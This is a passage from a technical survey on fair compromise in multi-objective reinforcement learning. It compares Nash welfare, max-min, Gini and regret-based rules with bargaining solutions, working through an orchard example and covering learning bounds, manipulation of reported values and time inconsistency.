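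If the second party's rewards quadrupled only because fruit is now counted in quarters, switching policies is a mistake. But if the second party really has four times as much, the first party is now the worse off, and someone who cares about the worst off has a good reason to switch. The second axiom rules out that reason. It is also stronger than the usual form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires only that a third option not affect how two others rank. Max-min and the Gini function both satisfy the usual form.

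Mandal and Gan also prove that, with n parties, the Nash policy gives each party at least 1/n of what it would get under the max-min policy. In the orchard, the neighbour gets 4.75 instead of 5.43, far more than the guaranteed half. In their worst case, one action gives 0.01 to each of ten parties, and another gives 1 to nine of them and almost nothing to the tenth. The max-min policy always takes the first action. The Nash policy takes the second about 90% of the time, which raises nine parties' returns about ninetyfold and cuts the tenth party's return to about 1/10 of its max-min value.

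### The cost of learning a fair policy

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can find the max-min or Gini policy with a linear program. For Nash welfare, the designer uses visit counts like those in Perny and Weng's program as the variables and maximises the sum of the logarithms of the parties' returns. This problem is concave, so standard methods solve it efficiently.

For an agent that must learn the transition probabilities, Mandal and Gan propose an optimistic algorithm. Before each episode, the agent considers every set of probabilities that is plausible given its data and finds the combination of probabilities and policy with the highest welfare. It follows that policy for one episode and updates its data. They measure learning regret as the welfare of the best policy minus that of the policy followed, added up over T episodes. With n parties, H steps per episode, S states,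 A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the bounds are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Welfare function | The algorithm loses at most | Any algorithm can lose at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | nH^(n+1) S√(AT) | n(H/2)^n √(SAT) |
| Max-min or Gini | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |

Even the lower bound for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of parties. Most of this growth comes from measuring welfare as a product of returns, rather than from learning being harder. Each return can be as high as H, so the product can be as high as H^n. With 20 steps, that is 400 for two parties and about 10 trillion for ten. In the example behind the lower bound, the best product is about (H/2)^n, and the loss as a share of that product is about n√(SAT), which grows only in proportion to n. Some growth is natural, because if each of ten returns is 1% too low, their product is almost 10%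 too low.

The upper bound is less reassuring because, if the best policy gives each of ten parties H/2, the bound divided by the best product includes a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The lower bound doesn't show that this factor is necessary.

Ju and colleagues measure learning regret with the sum of logarithms instead of the product. The best policy is the same, but their bound grows only polynomially with the number of parties. They point out that the two bounds aren't comparable, because one limits the shortfall in a sum of logarithms and the other limits the shortfall in a product. Their result also assumes that every party's return stays above some positive minimum, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The two papers give little reason to reject Nash welfare for being hard to learn.

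Another disadvantage of the Gini function is its running time in Mandal and Gan's algorithm. The optimistic step takes polynomial time for Nash and max-min welfare, but for the Gini function their method has to handle every ordering of the parties, so its running time grows faster than exponentially with the number of parties.

### Maximising Nash welfare in each run

These results all apply to the product of the parties' average returns. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) instead maximise the average welfare of individual runs, measured by the geometric mean (for two parties, the square root of the product of their returns). They do this so that a policy doesn't count as fair if it is unfair in every run and balances out only on average. In the orchard, each run of A has a geometric mean of 4.47, each run of C has 4, and each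 run of B has 4.90, so tossing a coin between A and C is worse than B on this criterion.

This problem is APX-hard, which means that, for some fixed factor, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within that factor of the best unless P = NP. The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible goods into a deterministic Markov decision process. Each state presents one item, and each action gives the item to one person, who receives a reward equal to the item's value to them. A policy with nearly the highest Nash welfare would give a nearly optimal division of the goods, which researchers already knew was hard to find. The product of average returns avoids this difficulty because giving an item to either of two people with equal probability counts as splitting it.

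Fan and colleagues therefore settle for an approximate method, Welfare Q-learning. Like Chebyshev Q-learning, it keeps a table with a vector of estimated returns for each action in each state, but it differs in two ways:

- When it updates the table, it assumes that the agent's next action will be the one whose estimated vector has the highest welfare.
- When it acts, it adds the rewards that each party has already received in this run to the estimated future returns, and takes the action with the highest welfare for the sum.

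The second change fixes the problem in the example where the neighbour gets 4 in spring, before the agent chooses among (6, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 6) in autumn. An agent that considered only autumn's returns would choose (3, 3), for totals of (3, 7) and a product of 21. With spring's returns included, it chooses (6, 0), for totals of (6, 4) and a product of 24.

Fan and colleagues also claim that the table always converges, but their proof wrongly assumes that a small change in the estimates causes only a small change in the next update. Suppose the estimates for two actions are (10, 2) and (4, 5), both with a product of 20. Raising the 2 to 2.01 gives the first action the higher product, while raising the 5 to 5.01 gives the second action the higher product. A difference of 0.01 can therefore switch the update between two very different vectors. The algorithm may still converge in practice.

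Welfare Q-learning was tested on two small grid worlds, with results averaged over 50 runs. In one, a taxi that could carry only one passenger at a time received a separate reward for each of several routes. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The best linear weights gave the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Serving each route for 227 steps before switching to the next did almost as well as Welfare Q-learning, but finding that interval took a separate search. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

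In the other world, an agent collected gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-learning again had the highest Nash welfare, and this time taking turns did clearly worse because the agent passed by nearby items of the other kinds. The comparison favours Welfare Q-learning because it was designed to maximise Nash welfare, the main score. But the policy that used the same table without counting past rewards also did worse, which is good evidence that counting them helps.

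### Learning a set of fair policies

A designer who doesn't know how strongly to favour the worse-off party could learn several fair policies and then choose among them. Perny and colleagues approximate the set of Lorenz-optimal value vectors. They start from a known result about covering the Pareto front to within a factor of 1 + ε. For every Pareto-optimal vector, such a cover contains a vector that is at least as good in every entry once its returns are multiplied by 1 + ε. A grid with logarithmic spacing shows why a small cover is enough. If two parties' returns are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and ε is 0.1, about 73 intervals span each party's range. The grid then has about 5,300 cells, and the cover needs at most one vector from each, however many policies there are.

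Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network for a range of Gini weights. The network takes the weights as an input, as a tunable agent does, but compares actions by the Gini function instead of a weighted sum. A second version also takes the rewards received so far as an input, and a third adds randomised actions.

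The paper's main theoretical result is that the best policy under the Gini function always lies in the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are best for some fixed linear weights. The idea is that the Gini function equals the lowest of several weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the parties. With ω = 0.8, for example, B's score is the lower of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4.

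The result is true only if the agent may randomise. Among the orchard's deterministic policies, the Gini function selects B at ω = 0.8, but no linear weights do. Siddique and colleagues miss this in their proof because they consider each assignment of the weights separately. A is the best policy with 0.8 on the agent's return, and C is the best with 0.8 on the neighbour's, but the Gini function selects neither.

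With randomisation, the best Gini policy at ω = 0.8 is the mixture that gives each party 5.43. It is in the convex coverage set because, like every mixture of A and C, it ties for best at w = 3/7. The set of fair policies can be small. As with the ordered weighted regret, the choice in the orchard changes only once, at ω = 4/7, here from A to the equal mixture. Varying α in the formula that Ju and colleagues use gives many more intermediate policies.

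Siddique and colleagues tested their methods on managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering resources, and advertising seven products. All three versions had higher Gini scores than three existing methods that learn sets of policies without considering fairness. This is expected because only the new methods were trained on the Gini function. Hypervolume is a more independent test. The basic version had slightly lower average hypervolume than the linear method it extends on all three tasks. The version with past rewards and randomised actions had the highest average on all three, although on two of them its lead was well within the variation between runs. The past rewards and randomised actions therefore seem to explain the gains in hypervolume better than the Gini function does.

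### Equal returns and unequal sacrifices

A defender of regret can reply that judging a policy by returns alone ignores how much each party gives up. In the orchard, the max-min mixture gives each party 5.43, which is 4.57 below the agent's ideal return but only 2.57 below the neighbour's. The gap between the two losses can be much larger. Ju and colleagues describe two jobs competing for one machine. Suppose full-time use of the machine is worth 100 to the first job's owner and 8 to the second's, and part-time use is worth a proportional share.

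| Rule | First owner's share of machine time | Returns | Regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 7.4% | (7.4, 7.4) | (92.6, 0.6) |
| Nash | 50% | (50, 4) | (50, 4) |
| Chebyshev, without scaling | 92.6% | (92.6, 0.6) | (7.4, 7.4) |

Under max-min, the first owner loses almost everything so that the second can receive 7.4 instead of 4. The less a party benefits from the machine, the more time it gets under this rule. Equalising regrets, however, leaves the second owner with almost nothing, because the first had more to lose.

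Which of these is fairer depends on why the first owner could gain more. If the returns are meals and the second owner is hungry, the first owner's lost opportunity seems a poor reason to leave the second with almost nothing. If the first owner built the machine, or if the second would be hard to satisfy however the machine is shared, a loss of 92.6 is a serious objection to equal returns. Nash welfare avoids both extremes by giving each owner half the machine's time. Perny and Weng's scaled version of the Chebyshev rule does the same here.

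## Which reference point and which units

Every rule for choosing among the orchard's policies measures a party's return on some scale and from some reference point, such as the ideal vector for regret or zero for Nash welfare. Three small changes to the orchard show how much these choices matter. Someone could count the neighbour's fruit in tenths, which multiplies all its returns by 10. The neighbour could receive 4 extra units of fruit a season whatever the agent does. Or a new policy D could become available, under which the agent keeps nothing and the returns are (0, 14).

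The table gives the deterministic policy each rule selects. The range-scaled Chebyshev rule is Perny and Weng's version with equal wᵢ. It divides each party's regret by the distance between that party's ideal value and its nadir estimate.

| Change | Plain sum | Chebyshev, unscaled | Chebyshev, range-scaled | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B | B |
| Neighbour's returns × 10 | C | C | B | B |
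| Neighbour's returns + 4 | A | B | B | A |
| Policy D added | D | C | C | B |

### Units

Counting the neighbour's fruit in tenths gives returns of (10, 20) for A, (6, 40) for B and (2, 80) for C. C has by far the highest sum. Its maximum regret is also the smallest, at 8, compared with 60 for A and 40 for B. Switching from B to C is a mistake if only the unit has changed. The range-scaled rule avoids this mistake by dividing the neighbour's regret by 60 instead of 6. Nash welfare also avoids it, because every policy's product grows tenfold and their order stays the same.

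In bargaining theory, the part of game theory that studies how parties settle on one of several possible agreements, this property is called scale invariance. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains why Nash required it. If a payoff function represents someone's preferences over gambles, multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. So preferences alone don't determine whether one unit of the agent's payoff matters as much as one unit of the neighbour's. That comparison requires other information. It is easy if both parties eat the same fruit, and much harder if their returns are satisfaction scores that a model has inferred from their behaviour.

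Range scaling still involves a comparison between people, because it assumes that each party's whole range, from the nadir to the ideal, matters equally. If the neighbour's return were 2 under A and 2.06 under C, the rule would give the neighbour's loss of 0.06 the same weight as the agent's loss of 8.

Even on a common scale, the rules can choose different outcomes. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) considers two parties who can each get at most 1 and can choose any mixture of (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, ε) and (0, 1). When ε is small, maximizing the sum gives (1, ε), which leaves the second party with almost nothing, while maximizing the product gives a point close to (½, ½).

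*Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) uses probabilities as a common scale instead. In its example, two Roman co-consuls compare a compromise with a random default by asking how likely each of them is to be worse off under the default. Suppose the default in the orchard is a coin toss between A and C. Each party would then have a one-half probability of being worse off than under B, so B treats them equally by this measure. The measure needs only each party's ranking of the outcomes, so the units don't matter, but with this default it would score (2.1, 7.9) the same as B.

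Nash welfare has the opposite weakness to the unscaled Chebyshev rule, because multiplying a party's returns by a positive constant doesn't change which policy it selects, but adding a constant can. With 4 extra units for the neighbour, the products are 60 for A, 48 for B and 24 for C, so the rule switches to A. The switch may be reasonable if the neighbour really has more to eat, but not if a programmer added the constant to keep the neighbour's return positive so that its logarithm exists. The constant doesn't change the neighbour's regret, because the neighbour's ideal value rises by the same amount as its return.

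### The link to bargaining theory

A bargaining problem consists of the value vectors the parties could agree on and a disagreement point d, which lists what each party gets if they fail to agree. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a solution that maximises the smallest relative gain,

minᵢ (vᵢ − dᵢ) / (idealᵢ − dᵢ).

A party's relative gain is 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its ideal value. If d is the nadir estimate, its range-scaled regret is

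(idealᵢ − vᵢ) / (idealᵢ − dᵢ) = 1 − (vᵢ − dᵢ) / (idealᵢ − dᵢ).

For each objective, the scaled regret and the relative gain add up to 1, so minimizing the largest scaled regret is the same as maximizing the smallest relative gain. The range-scaled Chebyshev rule therefore gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with the nadir estimate as the disagreement point. In the orchard, both result in a fair coin toss between A and C, with returns of (6, 5).

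The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the reference point d. The Nash welfare that Mandal and Gan defend is the special case in which d is zero for everyone, and maximising it gave about (6.33, 4.75). With d at (2, 2), the Nash solution is also (6, 5).

Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree here because both rules are Pareto-optimal, scale-invariant and symmetric (they treat parties in identical positions identically). In relative gains, A is (1, 0) and C is (0, 1), and the segment between them is symmetric, so any rule with these three properties must choose its midpoint. The two rules can differ only when the front is not symmetric after rescaling.

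The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also lies between equal gains and equal losses. In the orchard, equal gains over (2, 2) give (5.43, 5.43), and equal losses from the ideal give (6.57, 4.57). The second is Chun's equal-loss solution, which *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) identifies as Yu's distance rule at p = ∞. In *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2011) requires a rule to give each party at least the smaller of the amounts it would get under these two solutions, which here means 5.43 for the agent and 4.57 for the neighbour.

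With two parties, Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant rule that does so in every problem. When the disagreement point is set to zero and the returns are rescaled so that both parties have the same ideal value, equal gains and equal losses lead to the same point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so the rule has to choose it. Because the rule is scale-invariant, it must also choose the corresponding point in the original units. With three or more parties, Rachmilevitch shows that no scale-invariant rule gives this guarantee.

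Ties can also be a problem with more parties, because the party with the smallest relative gain may be unable to get more while others still can. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) extends the rule by maximising the smallest relative gain, then the next smallest, and so on.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that Kalai-Smorodinsky can give up large gains. Suppose B yielded only (3, 3) and the agent had to use a deterministic policy. A and C each leave one party at its disagreement value of 2, so the rule would select B, with a total of 6, even though the other two have totals of 12 and 10. The Nash solution measured from (2, 2) would also select B. Randomising avoids the worst of these losses. With two parties, a coin toss between their favourite policies already gives each at least half of its possible gain,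 provided both policies give everyone at least the disagreement value.

### Policies that nobody chooses

Adding D changes the Chebyshev choice, just as the earlier option of cutting down the trees did, even though neither version of the rule selects D. The ideal vector becomes (10, 14) and the nadir estimate (0, 2).

| Policy | Returns | Regrets | Range-scaled regrets | Product of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
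| A | (10, 2) | (0, 12) | (0, 1) | 20 |
| B | (6, 4) | (4, 10) | (0.4, 0.83) | 24 |
| C | (2, 8) | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.5) | 16 |
| D | (0, 14) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

C now has the smallest maximum regret on either scale. If D later becomes impossible, both versions select B again, even though C is still available and its returns have not changed.

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Nash's version for bargaining, parties who agree on an outcome should keep their agreement if they then learn that some of the other outcomes were never possible. Mandal and Gan's axiom of the same name is stronger. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because theorists dispute whether the excluded outcomes are irrelevant.

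Defenders of regret think they are not. B leaves the neighbour 4 below its best possible outcome if D is unavailable, and 10 below if D is available. If a compromise should divide sacrifices fairly, the size of each sacrifice matters, and that size depends on what was possible. Zeleny went further and called closeness to the perceived ideal the rationale of human choice.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a different requirement, individual monotonicity. If new options become available and the other party's ideal value stays the same, a party should not end up with less. Nash's solution fails this test. Suppose the agent learns to prune the trees so that A yields (10, 3) instead of (10, 2). The agent's ideal is still 10, and for almost any return the agent might ask for, the neighbour could now get more. With randomisation and a disagreement point of (0, 0), the solutions change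 as follows:

| Solution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6.33, 4.75) | (7.40, 4.63) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.13, 4.90) | (6.49, 5.19) |

Under Nash, the neighbour loses from an improvement that only added to what it could have.

For two parties who can randomise, the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence. If individual monotonicity replaces independence, the only rule is Kalai-Smorodinsky. The proofs in Kıbrıs's survey show how much these results depend on the disputed axioms.

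To derive the Nash solution, we can rescale the returns so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the solution is (1, 1). No available point can then have a total above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a higher product. All the available points therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which the highest total is 2. Any rule that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must choose (1, 1) from the larger set. If the rule also satisfies independence, it must choose (1, 1) from the smaller set too.

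For Kalai-Smorodinsky, we rescale so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal vector is (1, 1). The solution then gives both parties the same amount, z. We first consider only the mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (z, z). This set is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose (z, z) from it. Adding the remaining options doesn't raise either ideal value, so by monotonicity neither party can get less than z. No other available point gives both parties at least z, so the rule must still choose (z, z).

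Therefore, no rule can have all five properties. A designer who wants a stronger form of monotonicity, in which new options never hurt anyone, can equalise the parties' gains over the disagreement point. But that rule compares gains directly between parties, so it is not scale invariant.

A good objection to the defence of regret is that D leaves the agent with nothing, and a policy the agent would never accept shouldn't strengthen the neighbour's claim. The usual definition of Kalai-Smorodinsky avoids this by counting only agreements that give everyone at least the disagreement value. If that value is 2 for the agent, D doesn't count, and among deterministic policies the rule still chooses B. The range-scaled Chebyshev rule switches to C only because adding D also lowers the agent's nadir estimate from 2 to 0, which makes the agent's regret of 8 under C 80% of its range instead of all of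 it.

Axiomatic work on distance rules usually keeps the weaker form of independence that Yu and Leitmann listed, which applies only while the ideal vector stays the same. Voorneveld and van den Nouweland, in *An Axiomatization of the Euclidean Compromise Solution*, show that the p = 2 rule is the only one that satisfies this and five other axioms. Of the many distance rules that satisfy the rest, only p = 2 also satisfies the scaling axiom. Suppose the agent and its neighbour have equal regrets in a symmetric problem, and someone multiplies the neighbour's returns by 10. The axiom requires the neighbour's regret to become a tenth of the agent's in the new units, which is a hundredth in the old ones. The axiom describes the p = 2 rule accurately, but it is a poor argument for using the rule between people, because it makes the division of sacrifices depend on the units. *Axiomatizations of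 the Euclidean compromise solution* (2011) gives other characterisations based on consistency properties.

### What happens if they fail to agree

The choice of disagreement point can matter as much as the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The next table shows both solutions for mixtures of A and C.

| If they fail to agree | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
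| Neither gets anything | (0, 0) | (6.33, 4.75) | (6.13, 4.90) |
| Each gets its nadir estimate | (2, 2) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |
| The agent can feed itself well alone | (6, 2) | (8, 3.5) | (8, 3.5) |
| The agent can deprive the neighbour of everything | (2, 0) | (7.33, 4) | (6.57, 4.57) |

A party does better if its own fallback improves or if the other party's gets worse. An agent that can drive its neighbour away from the orchard gets more than one that can't, even if it never does so. This is plausible as a forecast of how negotiations go but much less attractive as a standard of fairness, so a designer may want to exclude fallbacks that consist of threats.

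Kıbrıs separates these two uses of a bargaining rule. The Nash solution has special support as a forecast because it approximates the outcome of games in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each refusal multiplies the pie's value by δ. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer, so the current proposer has to offer it δ times a proposer's share. The proposer therefore keeps 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) calculates in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* This share is two thirds at δ = 0.5 and 50.25% at δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, the outcome of such games approaches the Nash solution.

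In multi-objective optimisation, the nadir is a standard disagreement point, although *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) warns that the solution depends strongly on this choice. The nadir is easy to estimate, but it combines the agent's return under C with the neighbour's return under A, which can't both occur. In a social dilemma, the returns from mutual defection are a more realistic fallback. Garrido-Merchán points out that designers have to specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit.

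The reference point can also be a target that someone chooses. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, lets users state the levels they hope for, and shows why a computer shouldn't simply minimise the distance to them. If the target in the orchard is (6, 4), B meets it exactly, so its distance is zero and the search stops there. The fair coin is better for the neighbour, who gets 5, and the agent still gets 6, but minimising distance favours B because the coin is at distance 1. Wierzbicki's method keeps looking for improvements even when the agent can already reach the target. For example, maximising the smallest surplus over (6, 4) leads to (6.57, 4.57), which is better than B for both parties.

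### Exaggerating one's claims

If the parties supply their own ideal values, each gains by overstating its best case. Suppose the agent may mix A and C, and the neighbour claims an ideal above its true value of 8. Under the unscaled Chebyshev rule, a claim of 16 is enough to make the agent choose C alone. Range scaling makes exaggeration less effective, because a higher ideal also widens the range that the neighbour's regret is divided by. With the nadir estimate fixed at (2, 2), a claim of 14 raises the neighbour's true return from 5 to 6, and a claim of 100 raises it to about 7.65.

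The designer can avoid this by computing the ideal values from the parties' reported rewards. The neighbour then has to misstate its rewards to manipulate the result. Doubling all of them raises its true return from 4.57 to 5.6 under the unscaled rule, but has no effect under the range-scaled rule or Nash welfare.

Nash's solution doesn't use the ideal vector, so a party gains nothing by overstating its ideal return, but it can gain by overstating its fallback, the return it would get without an agreement. If the neighbour claims a fallback of 4 when the true value is 2, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both move from (6, 5) to (4.67, 6). Even with the disagreement point fixed at zero, the neighbour can gain by claiming that A is worthless to it. Nash welfare then chooses a mixture that gives the neighbour a true return of 5.75 instead of 4.75.

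Parties can also misrepresent how quickly further gains lose value to them. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both payoffs are linear, the Nash solution is a tariff of 0.5. If the country's payoff is instead the square root of the tariff, a small tariff already gives it much of the benefit, and the solution drops to 1/3 under Nash and 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. A country with the square-root payoff therefore gains by claiming that its payoff is linear.

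Crawford and Varian proved in 1979 that this is a general feature of the Nash solution when everyone knows which outcomes each party prefers but not how strongly. Each party does best to report the least curved payoff function that fits its known preferences, whatever the other party does. If they are dividing a single good, each gets half, whatever their true payoffs.

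## Whether the compromise lasts over time and in each run

A policy that is a fair compromise when the agent adopts it may not look like one later. Suppose the agent moves from the start to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and in each state it can follow A, B or C, with the usual returns of (10, 2), (6, 4) and (2, 8). A deterministic plan assigns one policy to each state. The ideal vector is still (10, 8) and the nadir estimate is still (2, 2).

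| Plan | Average returns | Range-scaled regrets | Product of average returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in both states | (10, 2) | (0, 1) | 20 |
| A in one, B in the other | (8, 3) | (0.25, 0.83) | 24 |
| A in one, C in the other | (6, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 30 |
| B in both states | (6, 4) | (0.5, 0.67) | 24 |
| B in one, C in the other | (4, 6) | (0.75, 0.33) | 24 |
| C in both states | (2, 8) | (1, 0) | 16 |

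The range-scaled Chebyshev rule selects A in one state and C in the other. Suppose it selects A in state 1. If the agent applies the rule again when it reaches state 1, the largest scaled regret is 1 under A, 0.67 under B and 1 under C, so it follows B. It would do the same in state 2. An agent that keeps reapplying the rule therefore averages (6, 4), which is no better for itself and worse for its neighbour than the (6, 5) it would average by keeping to the original plan.

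Nash welfare fails in the same way. At the start, the mixed plan has a product of 30, while choosing B in both states gives 24. On arrival, B has the highest product at 24, compared with 20 for A and 16 for C.

### Why Bellman's principle fails

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that after an optimal policy's first decision, its remaining decisions are optimal from whatever state is reached. *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) traces the principle's failure to objectives that are non-linear in averages. An overall average is the average of the averages in each state, but a product of overall averages is generally not the average of the products in each state. Switching from B to A in state 1 lowers the product there from 24 to 20. But if the agent follows C in state 2, the same switch raises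 the product of the overall averages from 24 to 30.

A weighted sum doesn't have this problem. Its overall value is the average of its values in the two states, so raising it in one state also raises it overall. At w = ½ the agent chooses A at the start and still prefers A when it arrives.

Parties who discount the future at different rates are an exception. If γ is 0.9 for the agent and 0.99 for the neighbour, a plan made today with equal weights gives the neighbour's fruit ten steps from now about 2.6 times the weight of the agent's. An agent that returned to equal weights after ten steps would abandon that plan.

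The best action in a state can also depend on how likely the agent was to reach that state. If state 1 has a probability of 90%, both Nash welfare and the range-scaled Chebyshev rule select B there and C in state 2. At 50%, they select A or C in state 1. Once the agent is in state 1, the probability of getting there no longer affects anybody's returns, but it still affects which action the original plan requires. Ogryczak and colleagues show that the best action under their ordered weighted regret similarly depends on the state in which the agent starts.

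The failure can occur even without chance. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) gives a deterministic example for the generalised Gini function with a weight of 5/9 on the smaller return. The same weights reverse the best choice in the earlier spring and autumn example, where the agent should take (6, 0) in autumn if the whole year counts, but (3, 3) if only autumn does. Decision theorists call such a reversal dynamic inconsistency.

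Randomising does not always prevent this either. In the example with states 1 and 2, a range-scaled agent allowed to randomise would toss a fair coin between A and C in either state and average (6, 5) after all, but only because the two states are identical. In the earlier example with dry and wet seasons, an agent that randomises but balances each season separately averages about (4.09, 4.09), whereas favouring itself in dry seasons and the neighbour in wet ones would give (4.5, 4.5).

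### The average vector or each run

The plan with A in one state and C in the other has the same weakness as a coin toss between A and C. The average is (6, 5), but in every run one party or the other gets only 2. Whether the plan or the coin toss counts as a compromise depends on when the designer applies the rule.

Under the expected-vector criterion, the designer averages the returns over runs and then applies the rule to the result. The literature calls this scalarised expected returns, or SER. Under the per-run criterion, called expected scalarised returns or ESR, the designer applies the rule to each run's returns and then averages the scores. *AETDICE* (2026), which presents a method for learning non-linear objectives from recorded data, notes that the order makes no difference for a linear function. For the other rules it can reverse the choice:

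| | B | Fair coin between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest scaled regret of the average returns | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Average over runs of the largest scaled regret | 0.67 | 1 |
| Product of the average returns | 24 | 30 |
| Average over runs of the product | 24 | 18 |

The coin looks better than B on the first criterion because the agent's good runs offset its bad ones, and likewise for the neighbour. This offsetting happens only across runs, not within one. Fan and colleagues give an extreme case, a lottery that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The geometric mean of the average returns is ½, but the geometric mean of the returns in each run is 0.

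Rădulescu and colleagues use commuting to explain when each criterion fits. A commuter who wants to keep travel costs within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time cares about averages over the month. Someone who can't be late on any day cares about each trip. The same distinction applies to the orchard. If the neighbour can store fruit, or use a good season to make up for a bad one, the average reasonably measures its welfare. If it has to live on what it gets this season, an average of 5 doesn't help when it receives 2.

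The per-run criterion also removes the reversal in the two-state example. Under Nash welfare averaged over runs, B is the best choice for both states at the start, and it is still the best choice once the agent reaches either state. But choosing B in both states lowers the neighbour's average return from 5 to 4 without raising the agent's.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the function to the rewards at every step and adds up the scores. This suits cases where a combination of rewards matters when it occurs, such as a dangerous state that good results later can't make up for. It is usually too strict for dividing fruit, because parties who take turns get unequal rewards at every step, even if their totals end up equal.

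### Keeping to the first plan

A designer who prefers the expected-vector criterion can have the agent choose a plan at the start and keep to it. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) calls this a pre-commitment strategy. If the objective satisfies Bellman's principle, this strategy is the same as that of an agent that optimises again at every step. Otherwise the two strategies can differ, as they do in the orchard.

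Perny and Weng's linear program finds the plan without dynamic programming, so finding it is not the main difficulty. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) shows that a version of Bellman's principle holds for the whole set of policies' values, even though it fails for a single compromise. A planner could therefore work backwards with sets of value vectors and apply the rule only once, at the start. In the two-state example, this combines three vectors from each state into nine plans with six different averages. The sets can become very large in bigger problems.

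The plan is harder to justify once the state is known. In state 1 the neighbour gets 2 under A and can point out that B would give it 4. The chance of getting 8 in state 2 was meant to compensate it, but state 2 didn't occur. The agent would lose 4 by switching to B, so the two parties wouldn't agree to change the plan, but a third party who reapplied the rule would change it.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) defends commitment. It discusses Haviv's constrained problem, in which the policy that is best from the start is no longer best from a state reached later. Haviv saw this as a violation of Bellman's principle, but the paper questions whether the later decision has to be optimal for the same problem. In the orchard, the agent in state 1 could choose the best action given that it would have followed C in state 2. A then gives a product of 30 and B gives 24,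 so the original plan is still right.

This defence shows that the plan is coherent, but the neighbour can reasonably reply that it gets nothing from returns in a state that never occurred. The disagreement is about whether a fair chance of the larger share counts as part of what a party receives. A designer should commit to the plan if they think it does, and otherwise use the per-run criterion.

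Siddique, Weng and Zimmer prove that the conflict disappears when the agent acts indefinitely and only the long-run average reward counts, provided the agent can get from any state to any other (apart from some that it eventually leaves for good). If states 1 and 2 keep recurring equally often, the neighbour's poor seasons in state 1 are averaged with good ones, so the long-run average is (6, 5) from either starting state. But this average doesn't reflect how long a party waits for its turn, so a neighbour that went hungry for the first hundred seasons would have the same average as one that never did.

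### Tracking past rewards

Siddique and colleagues prove that an agent that may randomise can be optimal without memory under the expected-vector criterion, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Under the per-run criterion, such a policy can do very badly.

Fan and colleagues show this with n parties. One party, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one party to leave out, and each of the others gets 1. An agent that remembers who got the first reward can leave that party out, so everyone gets exactly 1. An agent that observes only the current state can't do this reliably, because the state is the same whoever got the first reward. If it leaves out a party at random, each party still gets 1 on average, which is perfect by the expected-vector criterion. But with ten parties, somebody gets nothing in nine runs out of ten, and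 average Nash welfare is 0.1 instead of 1.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, describe how to restore a form of Bellman's principle for the per-run criterion. The agent's situation now includes the current state s, the vector R of rewards received so far and the number of steps left, t. Ignoring discounting, the best achievable average welfare is

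V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1),

where r(s, a) is the reward vector for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, and V(s, R, 0) is the welfare of R. The agent applies the welfare function only at the end of the run, to the totals, and works backwards from there.

Past rewards can reverse a decision, as in the earlier spring and autumn example, and the time left also matters. In Peng and colleagues' taxi example, a taxi in district A has three steps and can earn (3, 0) by staying, (0, 2) by going straight to district B, or (1, 1) by serving A once and then moving. The balanced result requires the taxi to take two different actions in the same district.

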